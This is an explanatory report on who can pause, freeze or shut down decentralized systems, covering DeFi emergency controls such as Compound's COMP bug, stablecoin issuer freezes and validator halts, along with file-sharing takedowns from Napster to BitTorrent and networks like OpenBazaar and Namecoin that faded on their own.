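Signing authority enabled a theft from Radiant Capital, a lending service, in October 2024, and was also needed to stop it. Attackers compromised developers' hardware wallets and used the stolen authority to take $50 million. According to Elem and Talmon, the theft began at 15:46 UTC, and Radiant's council had used its own authority to pause the service on every affected chain by 17:40. By 22:10 it had removed the compromised signers from the multisig.

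Some services separate the power to pause from the power to upgrade. Liqwid, for example, gave its core team a switch that needs only one signature and should halt its markets within 5 to 15 minutes if price data fail. A separate group of guardians can also pause the service, but only if several of them sign.

### Balancer's expired pause windows

Balancer is an exchange where people trade against pools of tokens that other users have deposited. On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited an error in how some of its older pools rounded numbers. They took more than $100 million across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025).

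Balancer had given these pools a pause function that expired after a set period, so that users would eventually not have to trust anyone with the power to pause the pools. Version 6 pools were still within their pause windows. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, emergency controls run by the monitoring company Hypernative activated within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause had stopped. The attackers continued to drain the version 5 pools, whose pause windows had expired.

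This is unusually good evidence for the value of a pause function, because the same attack hit both groups of pools on the same day. But a pause only helps after somebody notices the attack, and Payment Expert (2025) reported that the theft went on for several hours before anyone did.

Other people then used powers that Balancer itself didn't have:

- StakeWise, whose tokens were among those stolen, had a seven-member multisig that could destroy tokens in the attackers' wallet and issue replacements. Elem and Talmon put the recovery at $20.7 million.
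- Berachain's validators halted their whole chain, where, according to Bankless, about $12 million of users' money was exposed.
- Sonic, another blockchain, froze the suspected attackers' accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers but not permissions that the attackers had signed for a different address, and 78.5 percent of the money escaped.
- On Gnosis Chain, a board stopped major tokens from leaving through the bridge to other chains. The community then changed the chain's rules in December to recover $9.4 million.

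Balancer says these and other efforts protected or recovered 38 percent of the $121.1 million stolen, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. Other estimates of the total are about $128 million, reported on the day of the hack in Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025), and $94.8 million, in Elem and Talmon's note on Balancer's account.

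### Compound's race against a seven-day delay

Compound is a lending service on Ethereum that rewards its users with a token called COMP. Its developer, Compound Labs, handed control of the contracts to COMP holders. Every change needed a review, a vote and then a *time delay*, a fixed wait before an approved change takes effect. The whole process took at least seven days. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, it was meant to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through.

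On 29 September 2021 an update called Proposal 62 took effect and allowed some users to claim far too much COMP. Its author had intended to fix an earlier bug, and COMP holders had approved it by 729,781 votes to none. The approval process was designed to keep out bad code, but it failed to catch this error and then hindered the repair.

Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, said nobody had a key to stop the payments (The Block, *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*). A review by the security firm OpenZeppelin (2020) mentions an earlier patch that made some of Compound's functions pausable, but the distribution of COMP evidently wasn't one of them.

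Leshner first put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, because the faulty contract held a limited amount and most of the supply was in a separate reserve. More tokens then moved from the reserve into the faulty contract, raising the amount at risk to about 490,000 COMP. The table combines figures from CoinMarketCap, a cryptocurrency data site, and Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). The figure for 1 October is a reported loss of $70 million, converted to COMP at about $311 per token.

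| Date in 2021 | Total COMP claimed in error |
|---|---:|
| 29 September, faulty update takes effect | 0 |
| 1 October | about 225,000 |
| 3 October | 354,000 |
| 8 October, repair takes effect | about 363,000 |

If users claim tokens at a steady rate $r$, and $M$ tokens are at risk, the loss after a delay of $T$ is

$$L(T) = \min(M,\; rT)$$

During the first two days, users claimed about 112,500 COMP a day. At that rate, the original 280,000 would have lasted two and a half days and the full 490,000 a little over four, so either amount would have run out before a seven-day process finished. At the same rate, a pause after 30 minutes would have limited the loss to about 2,300 COMP, or roughly $700,000. Users claimed in uneven bursts, so the loss in the first half hour could have been much larger, but it would almost certainly still have been a small part of the final total.

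The loss was smaller than the formula's maximum because 130,000 COMP were still unclaimed when the repair took effect. Users also voluntarily returned 163,000, which left about 200,000 outstanding in mid-October, worth around $60 million.

Within hours of the bug's discovery, a community member submitted Proposal 63, which would have temporarily disabled COMP rewards. It won the vote, but the proposer canceled it because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming COMP. Voters instead chose Proposal 64, which repaired the bug without blocking those services.

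After the error, Tally, a company that makes voting software for such communities, discussed in its newsletter two ways a service could act faster. It could let a small group bypass the normal process in an emergency, as Compound's competitor Aave did, or allow fast-track votes with a shorter delay but a higher threshold for approval. Fast-track votes would keep the decision with token holders but would still be too slow to stop thefts that take minutes.

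A long delay also gives users time to withdraw their money if an attacker wins a governance vote, before the decision takes effect. Elem and Talmon cite research that attributes more than $300 million in losses to attacks on governance, including attacks that used briefly borrowed tokens.

### Issuer freezes

The company that issues a token can often block particular addresses from moving it. This is called an *issuer freeze*, and it works even when the address belongs to an immutable contract. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed stablecoin USDC, froze about $75,000 of USDC at Tornado Cash addresses.

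According to BlockSec, a company that sells transaction-screening tools, Tether owns the USDT contract and can freeze an address's tokens by blacklisting it, remove it from the blacklist, or permanently destroy the tokens there. Tether can then issue new tokens to victims or the police. Seizures of this kind typically require a court order, but the initial freeze doesn't. Tether freezes addresses in response to verified law enforcement requests, and it freezes those on the US sanctions list without waiting for a request.

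Tether also requires several people to approve each freeze. On the Tron blockchain this has sometimes warned the target, because the first signer's request is visible before the second signer confirms it. The gap has been as long as 44 minutes, and BlockSec cites a report that owners moved more than $78 million of illicit USDT during such gaps.

In 2025 Tether blacklisted 4,163 addresses on Ethereum and Tron, which together held $1.26 billion. A third were already empty. Tether removed only 150 from the blacklist within the year. By BlockSec's count, Tether froze more than $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses from 2023 to 2025.

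According to ForkLog, the analytics firm Elliptic counted about 5,700 blacklisted wallets holding around $2.5 billion by the end of 2025. Elliptic included several issuers, mainly Tether and Circle, so its total should be higher than BlockSec's for Tether alone, but it is not. This may be because BlockSec added up three years of freezes, including money that Tether later destroyed. The two firms may also have counted addresses differently.

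The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026) reports a much higher total from Tether itself, which now claims to have frozen more than 7 billion USDT and returned about 1.2 billion to owners and law enforcement.

That total includes money stolen from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. Attackers moved about $6.36 billion out of its wallets, most of it in around 20 minutes. Tether says it froze its share, about $1.57 billion, within 30 minutes. Circle froze $823 million, according to *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026). Most of the freezing happened within an hour of the alarm, according to a later reconstruction, *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026).

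The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026) reported that issuers had frozen about half of the stolen assets. More detailed figures from TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm, reported in IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*, imply about 42 percent. The IBTimes UK article adds that the attackers still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. No company issues ether or bitcoin, so none could freeze these holdings.

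A freeze can also hit the wrong person, and the issuer decides how quickly to correct it. The payment company Conduit is suing Tether over a wallet with $2.76 million that Tether froze for more than a year. Vedomosti's *Криптовалюта с выключателем* (2026) reports Conduit's claims that the freeze arose from a Brazilian investigation of a former customer and that the police had never asked about this wallet. These are one side's allegations, but someone in Conduit's position cannot appeal before the freeze takes effect.

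An issuer can also use its powers to get around sanctions. Vedomosti reports that after Tether froze the USDT of Garantex, a sanctioned exchange, Garantex's users moved to a ruble-backed token called A7A5. When the United States sanctioned wallets that held A7A5, the token's administrators destroyed the tokens in them and issued new ones.

### Validators who freeze, halt or rewrite a chain

No issuer can freeze a blockchain's own currency, but the chain's validators can if enough of them cooperate. In May 2025, attackers stole about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Validators froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from two of the attackers' addresses, while everyone else could still use the chain.

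The freeze kept the money in place but didn't return it. Cetus asked for a vote on a chain upgrade that would move the money without the attackers' signatures. The Sui Foundation abstained, and validators and other holders with 90.9 percent of the voting weight approved it. This coalition, already large enough to censor a transaction, thereby transferred control of the money to a wallet that needed four of six signatures. The wallet's keyholders included Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm.

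BNB Chain's validators used a much broader power in October 2022, when an attacker exploited the bridge between two of its networks and stole what Elem and Talmon estimate was $570 million. The validators agreed to stop producing blocks, which limited further losses but left everyone else unable to use the chain until they restarted it. The chain's developers also wrote a blacklist of addresses into its software. Elem and Talmon classify the halt as the act of a "signer set", the same label they give to a company with an admin key, although they describe many validators coordinating. The two cases are quite different by the smallest-number test, because a company can act alone.

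Ethereum had no built-in freeze when it faced a similar decision in 2016. That June, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts. The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks, which gave the community time to argue about how to respond. On 20 July most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it.

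This was a *hard fork*, a change of rules that splits a blockchain if some participants refuse it. Some did, and kept the original record going as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's balance was still intact. The fork reversed the theft for everyone who accepted the new chain, but it couldn't shut down the old one.

The exchange Bybit (2025) reviewed 166 blockchains and found that 16 could freeze users' money and another 19 could add the ability with minor changes. According to Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues*, each of the 16 uses a blacklist in the chain's public code, in validators' private configuration files, or in a smart contract.

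VeChain, one of the 16, denied having a hidden power. Its validators enforce a blocklist, but it said the community had voted for this after a theft in 2019. The number of chains with freeze functions is therefore a poor guide to how many people must agree to use them. It also excludes chains like Ethereum, whose participants can still respond to a theft by installing new software, although this takes much longer.

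ForkLog's summary of the Bybit study listed Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions on top of Ethereum, among those that could quickly add a freeze. In April 2026 Arbitrum's Security Council used emergency powers to move 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of an address linked to a theft from the service Kelp DAO. Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* (2026) reports that nine of the council's twelve members approved the move. According to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*, law enforcement had given the council information about the attacker's identity, and the move affected no other users. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) says that only a further Arbitrum governance decision can release the money. The council could not have moved the ether if it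 had been on Ethereum itself.

### Whether to keep an off-switch

Elem and Talmon turn the choice between these powers into a cost calculation. For an emergency mechanism $m$, it can be written as

$$\text{ExpectedCost}(m) = C_m + \sum_h p_h\,(T_m D_h + B_m)$$

Here $p_h$ is the probability of incident $h$, $D_h$ is the damage it does per hour, and $T_m$ is the number of hours the mechanism takes to contain it. $B_m$ is the disruption to people not involved in the incident. $C_m$ is the ongoing burden on users of giving someone this power, even if nobody uses it. At Compound, $T_m$ was very large. On BNB Chain, it was much smaller, but $B_m$ was high because the halt affected every user.

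The formula is useful for comparing designs, but its damage term has no upper limit, so in Compound's case it would keep adding losses after the tokens had run out. The standing cost is even harder to estimate. Elem and Talmon adjust it for the tone of forum and Twitter posts, which software scored from -1 (hostile) to 1 (favorable). The 271 posts averaged 0.028, which would change the estimated cost by less than 3 percent. They acknowledge that designers should treat such quantities as aids to thinking.

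In their results, keyholders acted fastest but contained only 38.0 percent of losses on average, compared with 54.4 percent for councils. This doesn't prove that councils do better, because there were only nine council cases and keyholders may have faced different kinds of attack, but it does mean that the speed of a response is a poor guide to how much money it will save. The average for votes was 87.8 percent, but it came from only five cases, which included recoveries after somebody else had already frozen the money.

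The best argument for giving up these powers is that other people can get hold of them. A thief can steal a key, as at Radiant, its rightful holder can abuse it, and a government can order the holder to use it. BlockSec notes that under the GENIUS Act, a US law passed in July 2025, foreign stablecoin issuers must show that they can comply with lawful orders to freeze assets. A developer who has destroyed the only admin key can't obey such an order, and doesn't have to persuade users that the key is safe.

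Services without an off-switch, however, have to rely on other people when something goes wrong, which is not a dependable safety measure. In March 2023 an attacker took $197 million from Euler Finance, a lending service that had no key to stop it immediately. Euler got money back by negotiating with the attacker. Compound had to hope that users would return its tokens.

How much harm a key can do depends on what it controls. In October 2021 users had deposited $18.5 billion in Compound and borrowed $7.5 billion, which left about $11 billion in the contracts. A key that could rewrite those contracts would have put most of that money at risk. Even a 1-in-180 chance that a thief would steal the key and take everything would have meant an expected loss of about $60 million, as much as the COMP still missing after the accident. A key that could only pause the distribution of COMP would have stopped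 the accident without giving a thief access to anyone's deposits. A thief or a court could still have used it to withhold rewards, but token holders could have replaced the keyholder by vote.

Narrow powers also seem to work about as well as broad ones. In Elem and Talmon's verified cases, actions against particular accounts or functions contained 43.5 percent of losses on average, compared with 40.4 percent for actions against whole services or chains. The difference is too small to favor either kind, so there is little reason to halt an entire chain when a narrower freeze is available.

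Expiry dates are a reasonable compromise between keeping a power and giving it up, but the Balancer case shows that the date is hard to choose. Elem and Talmon recommend that a pause function expire only after the code has passed certain tests, such as a mathematical proof of its correctness or a long bug bounty that turns up nothing critical. This is better than a fixed date, but it doesn't guarantee that the code is safe. Balancer had undergone several audits, and the vulnerable pools had run for years before anyone exploited the error (FXStreet, 2025).

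After StakeWise's multisig had recovered the stolen tokens, the team began a vote to renounce the ability to do so again. Users would no longer have to trust seven keyholders with their tokens, but nobody could destroy and reissue tokens stolen in another theft.

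## File sharing from Napster to BitTorrent

Years before anyone could renounce an admin key, courts were trying to shut down software that ran on its users' computers. File-sharing programs let people copy music, films and other files from each other. Much of the copying infringed copyright, so record companies and film studios sued the firms and people behind it. How much of the copying they could stop depended largely on how each network helped its users find files.

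### Napster and Gnutella

Napster, released in 1999, copied songs directly between users' computers, but users found those songs by searching an index on Napster's own servers. The record companies sued and won, in one of several early cases that the Congressional Research Service lists as industry victories. Napster switched off its service in July 2001. The songs were still on users' hard drives, but the program could no longer find them without the index, so Napster scored one on the smallest-number test.

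Gnutella, which appeared in 2000, had no index to close. Each computer connected to a few neighbors and sent them its search requests. The neighbors passed the requests on to their own neighbors, and any computer with a matching file answered. Ramirez, Díaz-Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative to Crawlers*, call this method flooding. Every request carried a counter that dropped by one at each step, and a computer that received a request with the counter at zero discarded it. If every computer has four neighbors and the counter allows seven steps, a request reaches at most

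$$4\,(1 + 3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^6) = 4{,}372 \text{ computers}$$

A search could therefore miss most of a large network. Rasti, Stutzbach and Rejaie (2006) tracked Gnutella for 15 months, during which it quadrupled to more than three million computers online at once. By then it had a two-tier design, in which some computers handled searches for others.

Nobody ran Gnutella as a whole, but most people used it through software from a handful of companies, and a court could reach those.

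### The Grokster ruling

Two such companies, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away file-sharing programs and kept no central index. StreamCast's program used the Gnutella network, and Grokster's used a similar one called FastTrack. A federal appeals court held that neither company was liable for what its users copied. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the first time a court had shielded the makers of such software in a case about music piracy.

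The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2005. It held in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* that a company distributing a product in order to promote infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. The studios had to show that the companies intended to promote infringement, that their software was suitable for it, and that users had infringed. The justices found substantial evidence on every point and sent the case back to the lower courts.

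Grokster settled that November and stopped distributing its program, but the FastTrack network continued to run through other companies' software. The ruling gave copyright holders a way to close a firm that had no control over the network, but they had to find someone who intended to promote infringement. It was much less useful against an open protocol that anyone could implement.

### LimeWire's off-switch

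LimeWire was the most popular program for Gnutella. In 2008 its maker told a court that it could not disable the program once a user had installed it, and that people could keep using it without interruption if the company closed. This was no longer true by July 2010, when the company released version 5.5.11. According to Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog at Princeton University, that version stopped working when the company announced a newer one, and stayed disabled until the user installed the update.

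On 26 October 2010 a federal judge ordered the company to stop distributing LimeWire and to disable the copies already in use. That day the company announced a new version, which it never released. The announcement triggered a forced-upgrade feature that shut off most users. Freedom to Tinker infers that the company had built the feature because it expected the order. The timing supports this, although a developer could also want to force upgrades for ordinary reasons.

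Sandvine, a company that helps internet providers manage traffic, measured Gnutella before and after the order. The table combines 2010 figures from *BitTorrent still dominates global internet traffic* (2010), an article on the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak, with figures from Sandvine's *Global Internet Phenomena Report* (2011). Upstream traffic is the data that users send.

| Share of North American peak-hour traffic | 2010, before the order | March 2011 |
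|---|---:|---:|
| Gnutella, upstream only | 11.18% | 2.12% |
| BitTorrent, upstream only | 34.31% | 52.01% |
| All file sharing, both directions | 19.2% | 18.8% |

Gnutella's share fell by 81 percent, while file sharing as a whole hardly changed. Some LimeWire users probably moved to BitTorrent, but the figures measure traffic, not users, so we can't tell how many. TorrentFreak also warns that Sandvine, which sells equipment for controlling file sharing, might benefit from overstating it. That bias would affect both columns, so it is unlikely to explain the fall.

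Surveys by the market research firm NPD suggest that some people stopped using file-sharing services after LimeWire closed. The share of American internet users who used them fell from 12 percent in the third quarter of 2010 to 9 percent in the fourth, according to *Music Piracy Down After LimeWire Closure*. Complete Music Update's *Did LimeWire's demise result in an instant fall in file-sharing?* (2011) raises the possibility that this partly continued an older decline, since the figure had been 16 percent in late 2007. But the closure probably caused most of the drop, because the share fell about eight times as fast in that quarter as it had over the previous eleven.

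Others switched to FrostWire, a similar program, whose share of file sharers rose from 10 to 21 percent, according to Digital Trends. LimeWire's maker had kept a list of spammers' addresses that its program refused to contact, but the program's last update emptied the list. Spam soon spread through Gnutella, and in June 2011 FrostWire's developers announced that they would drop the network in favor of BitTorrent.

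JURIST's *Record companies reach settlement with file-sharing site LimeWire* (2011) reports that the company paid the record labels $105 million to settle the case. The order had closed the company and disabled most copies of its software. Other programs could still use Gnutella, but the network had depended on that one company far more than its design suggested.

### How BitTorrent works without a server

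Bram Cohen, an American programmer, released BitTorrent in July 2001. Someone who wants to share a file first creates a *torrent*, a small description of the file and the pieces it is split into. The computers sharing that file form a *swarm*. Each one downloads the pieces it is missing from the others and uploads the pieces it has. Torrent websites hosted only the descriptions (TorrentFreak, *BitTorrent Turns 20*, 2021).

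At first, a server called a *tracker* gave newcomers a list of the computers in each swarm. The tracker held none of the files, but shutting it down prevented newcomers from joining any swarm that relied on it alone. In 2005, BitTorrent programs began to share this job among their users through a *distributed hash table*, or DHT, a directory split across many computers. *DHT Protocol* (Loewenstern and Norberg, 2008) states that "each peer becomes a tracker."

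Each torrent has a 160-bit number called an *infohash*, which the software computes from the torrent's description. Each computer in the DHT, known as a *node*, picks a random number from the same range as its own identifier. Nodes keep the membership lists of torrents whose infohashes are close to their identifiers. The distance between two numbers $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b) = a \oplus b$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and reading the result as an ordinary binary number. This distance has nothing to do with geography. A program finds a swarm as follows:

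1. It gets the infohash, usually from a *magnet link* on a website, and the address of at least one node.
2. It asks the nodes it knows that are closest to the infohash for members of the swarm.
3. A node that has the membership list returns it. Any other node returns the addresses of the closest nodes it knows.
4. The program asks those nodes in turn, and continues until it can't find any closer ones.
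5. It connects to the swarm and gives its own address to the closest nodes, so that later arrivals can find it.

Suppose the numbers had only four bits and the infohash was 1011. A program that knows nodes 0010 and 1100 calculates distances of 9 and 7, so it asks 1100. That node refers it to 1000, at distance 3. Node 1000 refers it to 1010, which is at distance 1 and has the list.

The search works because every node knows some others at each range of distance. Ramirez and colleagues explain that a node groups its contacts by how many leading bits they share with its own identifier. Each referral therefore usually leads to a node whose identifier matches at least one more bit of the infohash, which roughly halves the range left to search. With ten million nodes, a search should take no more than about $\log_2 10{,}000{,}000 \approx 23$ rounds. Several nodes hold each list, so it doesn't matter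 much if one goes offline.

A new user still needs a first contact in the network. The code of one BitTorrent library, Docs.rs' *rbit 0.2.2*, lists three servers that appear to serve this purpose. They are not a chokepoint, because if all three closed, programs already in the network could continue with the contacts they had, and a newcomer could get an address from a torrent file or another user.

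Users also can't search the DHT for a film by its title, so they get infohashes from websites. For this reason, Freedom to Tinker argued in 2011 that BitTorrent resembled Napster more than Gnutella. The comparison is fair for searching but misleading about shutdown, because Napster had the only index to its network, while any number of websites can list the same torrents. A new site can also build its list from the DHT. *MagnetDB* (2025) used a free crawler to collect torrents from the DHT for a dataset on films and television.

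### The raids on The Pirate Bay

The best-known torrent website is The Pirate Bay, which began in Sweden in 2003. One of its founders told the podcast Darknet Diaries that it was a group effort and that nobody was sure who had started it. The authorities still prosecuted people involved and seized servers.

Swedish police first raided The Pirate Bay in May 2006, and the site was back after about three days. In 2009 a Stockholm court convicted four men connected with it, but it stayed up. Police raided it again in December 2014. This time it took more than seven weeks to return, though another torrent site put a copy of its listings online within days.

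Neither raid on The Pirate Bay stopped BitTorrent. The first may have disrupted more downloads, because the site was then running a large tracker. By 2014 it had closed the tracker and replaced most of its torrent files with magnet links. People who already had a link could keep downloading through the DHT during that year's outage, but everyone else had to look on another website.

### Free riding and the death of torrents

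BitTorrent remains available because people keep choosing to run it. A file-sharing user can leave at any time, or stay and download files without sharing any. Conficker, by contrast, started and kept running on infected computers without their owners' consent.

Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, sampled the network's messages for 24 hours and found that almost 70 percent of users shared no files. The top 1 percent of sharing computers returned nearly half of all responses to searches, and many of the others offered files that few people wanted. Adar and Huberman warned that the network might collapse before the copyright disputes were settled.

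Gnutella didn't collapse under free riding, and Rasti and colleagues later found it growing fast. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* offers a theoretical reason, with models in which such networks work well despite a lot of free riding. Copying a song doesn't use it up, so a small minority can supply everyone else as long as their connections can handle the traffic. The warning about free riding was still partly right. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) found that the network's performance was getting worse. The network was also vulnerable because it relied on so few people, and losing one heavy sharer did more damage than losing hundreds of ordinary users.

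BitTorrent reduces free riding by having each user's program send pieces preferentially to users who send pieces in return. But a user with a complete copy no longer needs pieces, and so gains nothing by staying connected. If everyone with a complete copy leaves, the remaining users may be missing a piece that none of them can supply.

A simple model shows how soon this can happen. Suppose a new torrent attracts $\lambda_0$ downloaders a day and that interest then fades exponentially, with a time constant of $\tau$ days. If people keep sharing for an average of $s$ days after they finish, and $s$ is much shorter than $\tau$, the expected number of complete copies online at time $t$ is about $\lambda_0 s\,e^{-t/\tau}$. This falls below one after

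$$T = \tau \ln(\lambda_0 s)$$

If a torrent initially attracts 100 new downloaders a day, that rate decays with a time constant of ten days, and each downloader shares the file for half a day, the torrent lasts about 39 days. Doubling the initial rate adds only seven days. But one person who never stops sharing can keep the file available indefinitely.

*The Oldest Living Torrent is 20 Years Old* (2023), a blog post by hackadi06 that draws on TorrentFreak's reporting, describes *The Fanimatrix*, a 16-minute amateur film from New Zealand, as the oldest torrent still active. Long-lived torrents are easy to notice because they survived. Without a volunteer committed to seeding it, a torrent will usually die once interest fades, even though the DHT still works and websites still list it.

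BitTorrent users store only the files they choose, whereas running the blockchain behind Tornado Cash preserves every contract on it. Most of what BitTorrent users once shared could therefore disappear while the protocol kept working. A dead torrent can come back if someone who still has the complete file starts sharing it again. Old links will work because the infohash stays the same.

### Lawsuits and legal services

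BitTorrent's share of upstream traffic on fixed networks fell from a third in 2013 to 10 percent in 2022 and 4 percent in 2024, according to Sandvine figures reported in TechSpot's *BitTorrent dethroned as the main source of internet's upstream traffic*. It still has many users. In Poland, a survey from April and May 2026 found that 13 percent of online viewers, or about three million people, used torrents, up from 9 percent a year earlier, as reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Platformy streamingowe mają problem. Polacy coraz częściej rezygnują z abonamentów*.

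A common explanation for the long decline is that Netflix, Spotify and similar services did more than lawsuits to make piracy less attractive. The early evidence fits this. Broido, Brownlee and colleagues found that file sharing never declined after record companies began suing individual users in 2003, although news reports claimed it had fallen sharply. They looked for patterns in the traffic itself, which let them recognize file sharing that simpler methods missed. As streaming grew, BitTorrent's share of all traffic fell from 31 percent in 2008 to 5 percent in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How streaming video has outpaced file-sharing across the globe*.

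A fall in BitTorrent's share of internet traffic doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people are sharing files. Streaming video uses so much data that it would have reduced that share even if nobody had stopped using BitTorrent. In 2012, TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent Traffic Increases 40% in Half a Year* reported that BitTorrent's traffic had grown while its share had shrunk.

Periods when file sharing's share of traffic rose are more informative, because file sharing then had to grow faster than other traffic. In 2018 it rose to 22 percent of global upstream traffic, nearly all of it BitTorrent (TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent Traffic is Not Dead, It's Making a Comeback*). *Piracy revived*, from AppLogic Networks (formerly Sandvine), reported a further rise and attributed it to video services splitting popular shows among too many subscriptions. In the Polish survey, a third of torrent users also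 said they were already paying for too many subscriptions. Torrent users were about as likely as other people to pay for legal video, according to Telepolis' *Polacy masowo wracają do torrentów. Klapki spadły z oczu*, so many of them seem to use torrents to supplement legal services. Yet BitTorrent's share fell again after 2018 without any obvious return to fewer subscriptions, so fragmentation can't be the whole explanation.

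LimeWire is still the best evidence that lawsuits can reduce file sharing, since its use dropped within weeks of a court order. That order worked unusually well because the company could disable its users' software, and BitTorrent has no equivalent. Legal alternatives to piracy therefore probably did more than lawsuits to reduce BitTorrent's use, though the traffic figures exaggerate their effect. Some people also switched to other kinds of piracy. Stream ripping, or saving songs from streaming sites, now makes up nearly 80 percent of music piracy worldwide, according to OFFNews' *Близо 110 милиона посещения на пиратски сайтове у нас отчита доклад*.

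Bulgaria is an exception, with torrent sites receiving 84.4 percent of visits to music piracy sites in 2025. The country's highest civil court confirmed in February 2026 that Bulgarian law lacks clear rules for ordering internet providers to block such sites, which may help explain why they remain popular. Even without any blocking, however, visits to music piracy sites fell by 10.5 percent in 2023 and 18.2 percent in 2024.

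## Decentralized networks that faded without a takedown

Decentralized networks that lost their users early rarely attract lawsuits or researchers, so they drop out of the record. The networks that remain in it include BitTorrent, which has run for 25 years, and Bitcoin, which has run for 17. Generalizing from such cases overstates how long software without an owner tends to last, a mistake statisticians call *survivorship bias*. If developers launched 100 ownerless networks and five were still in use ten years later, someone who studied only those five would conclude that such networks always survive.

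OpenBazaar, Namecoin, ZeroNet, Gnutella and Ethereum Classic all weakened without anyone seizing the network, although a court order started Gnutella's decline. Including them helps correct for survivorship bias, but the sample still favors more successful networks, because people could only measure networks while they were running, and many failed networks never had enough users to interest anyone.

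### OpenBazaar's empty market

OpenBazaar was a marketplace where buyers and sellers paid in cryptocurrency. It grew out of a 2014 prototype that programmers wrote after the authorities seized Silk Road, an online drug market. OpenBazaar's users connected directly to each other's computers, so a similar seizure could not have closed it.

For *Open Market or Ghost Town?* (2020), Arps and Christin crawled the network several times a day for about 14 months, ending in September 2019. They found 6,651 participants, but saw 3,521 of them for no more than a day. On an average day, only about 80 were online at the same time.

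OpenBazaar faded partly because of how its software stored shops. According to BeInCrypto's *Whatever Became of Decentralized Marketplace OpenBazaar*, a seller had to keep a computer on almost around the clock or attract visitors every day. A new shop without visitors disappeared whenever its owner went offline. Buyers therefore found few shops, and sellers who found few buyers gave up. OpenBazaar's developers issued their last release in 2020.

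### How fast a network can shrink

A network shrinks whenever people leave faster than others join. Suppose that each month 5 percent of its nodes leave and new ones equal to 3 percent of its current size join. After $t$ months, a network that started with $N_0$ nodes has

$$N_t = N_0\,(1 - 0.05 + 0.03)^t = N_0 \times 0.98^t$$

and it halves in

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.98} \approx 34 \text{ months}$$

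At this rate, a network of 10,000 nodes would take nine and a half years to fall to 1,000. But the calculation assumes that a small network attracts newcomers as easily as a large one, which was clearly false of OpenBazaar. If the joining rate instead falls in proportion to the network's size, the rule becomes

$$N_{t+1} = N_t\left(0.95 + 0.03\,\frac{N_t}{N_0}\right)$$

The network then halves in 25 months and falls to a tenth of its original size in 63 months instead of 114. It would shrink even faster if existing users also became more likely to leave as the network got smaller.

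The opposite effect is also possible, because casual users tend to leave first and those who remain may be committed enough to slow the decline. Conficker's decline slowed in a similar way once mostly neglected machines were left. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how many participants the network needs to be useful. A marketplace needs many strangers online at once, whereas people can consult a public register as long as one up-to-date copy is available.

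### Namecoin's unused names

Namecoin started in 2011 as the first separate blockchain modeled on Bitcoin. Its main purpose was to let people register web addresses ending in .bit that no authority could seize. Users registered a lot of names. In 2015, Kalodner, Carlsten and colleagues, in *An empirical study of Namecoin and lessons for decentralized namespace design*, checked how many led to a real website.

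| .bit domains remaining after each check | Number |
|---|---:|
| Registered | 119,624 |
| Set up to lead to a server | 9,354 |
| Returned a web page | 5,374 |
| Not owned by three large squatters | 745 |
| Not a duplicate of another site | 455 |
| Not an error message or default page | 278 |
| At least 15 words and images | 222 |
| Not also available at an ordinary address | 28 |

Namecoin's developers reject the final figure in the project's *FAQ*, because the last check excluded 111 sites that had both a .bit address and an ordinary one, the setup they usually recommend. They prefer a count of 139. This is the better measure of use, since a backup address is useful even before anyone needs it, but 139 sites were still only about 0.1 percent of the registered domains.

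Most of the other names belonged to *squatters*, who register names in the hope of selling them. Registration first cost 50 namecoins, but the fee halved about every two months until only small charges remained. Kalodner and colleagues estimated that squatters held at least 76 percent of .bit domains. Somebody had already registered every name of one or two characters. Yet the study found only about 250 transactions in Namecoin's history that might have been sales. Newcomers found many of the best names taken and almost nothing to visit, so they had little reason to install the software that most of them needed to open .bit sites.

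A Namecoin name expires after about 250 days unless its owner renews it, so names gradually lapse when people lose interest. By late 2019 the number of active domains had fallen by about a quarter, to 91,106, according to *Unravelling Ariadne's Thread* (2019).

Services were also leaving Namecoin. Blockstack ID, an identity service, had started there and registered over 33,000 entries before moving to Bitcoin. *Blockstack* (2018), a summary of the developers' experience, lists concerns about security and reliability after a year in operation. In June 2019, OpenNIC, a volunteer alternative to the usual domain-name system, voted 13 to 2 to stop looking up Namecoin's .bit names. People who used its servers had been able to visit .bit sites without installing anything. Namecoin's own developers had asked for the change, even though it made .bit sites harder to reach, because whoever ran such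 a server could censor or falsify its answers.

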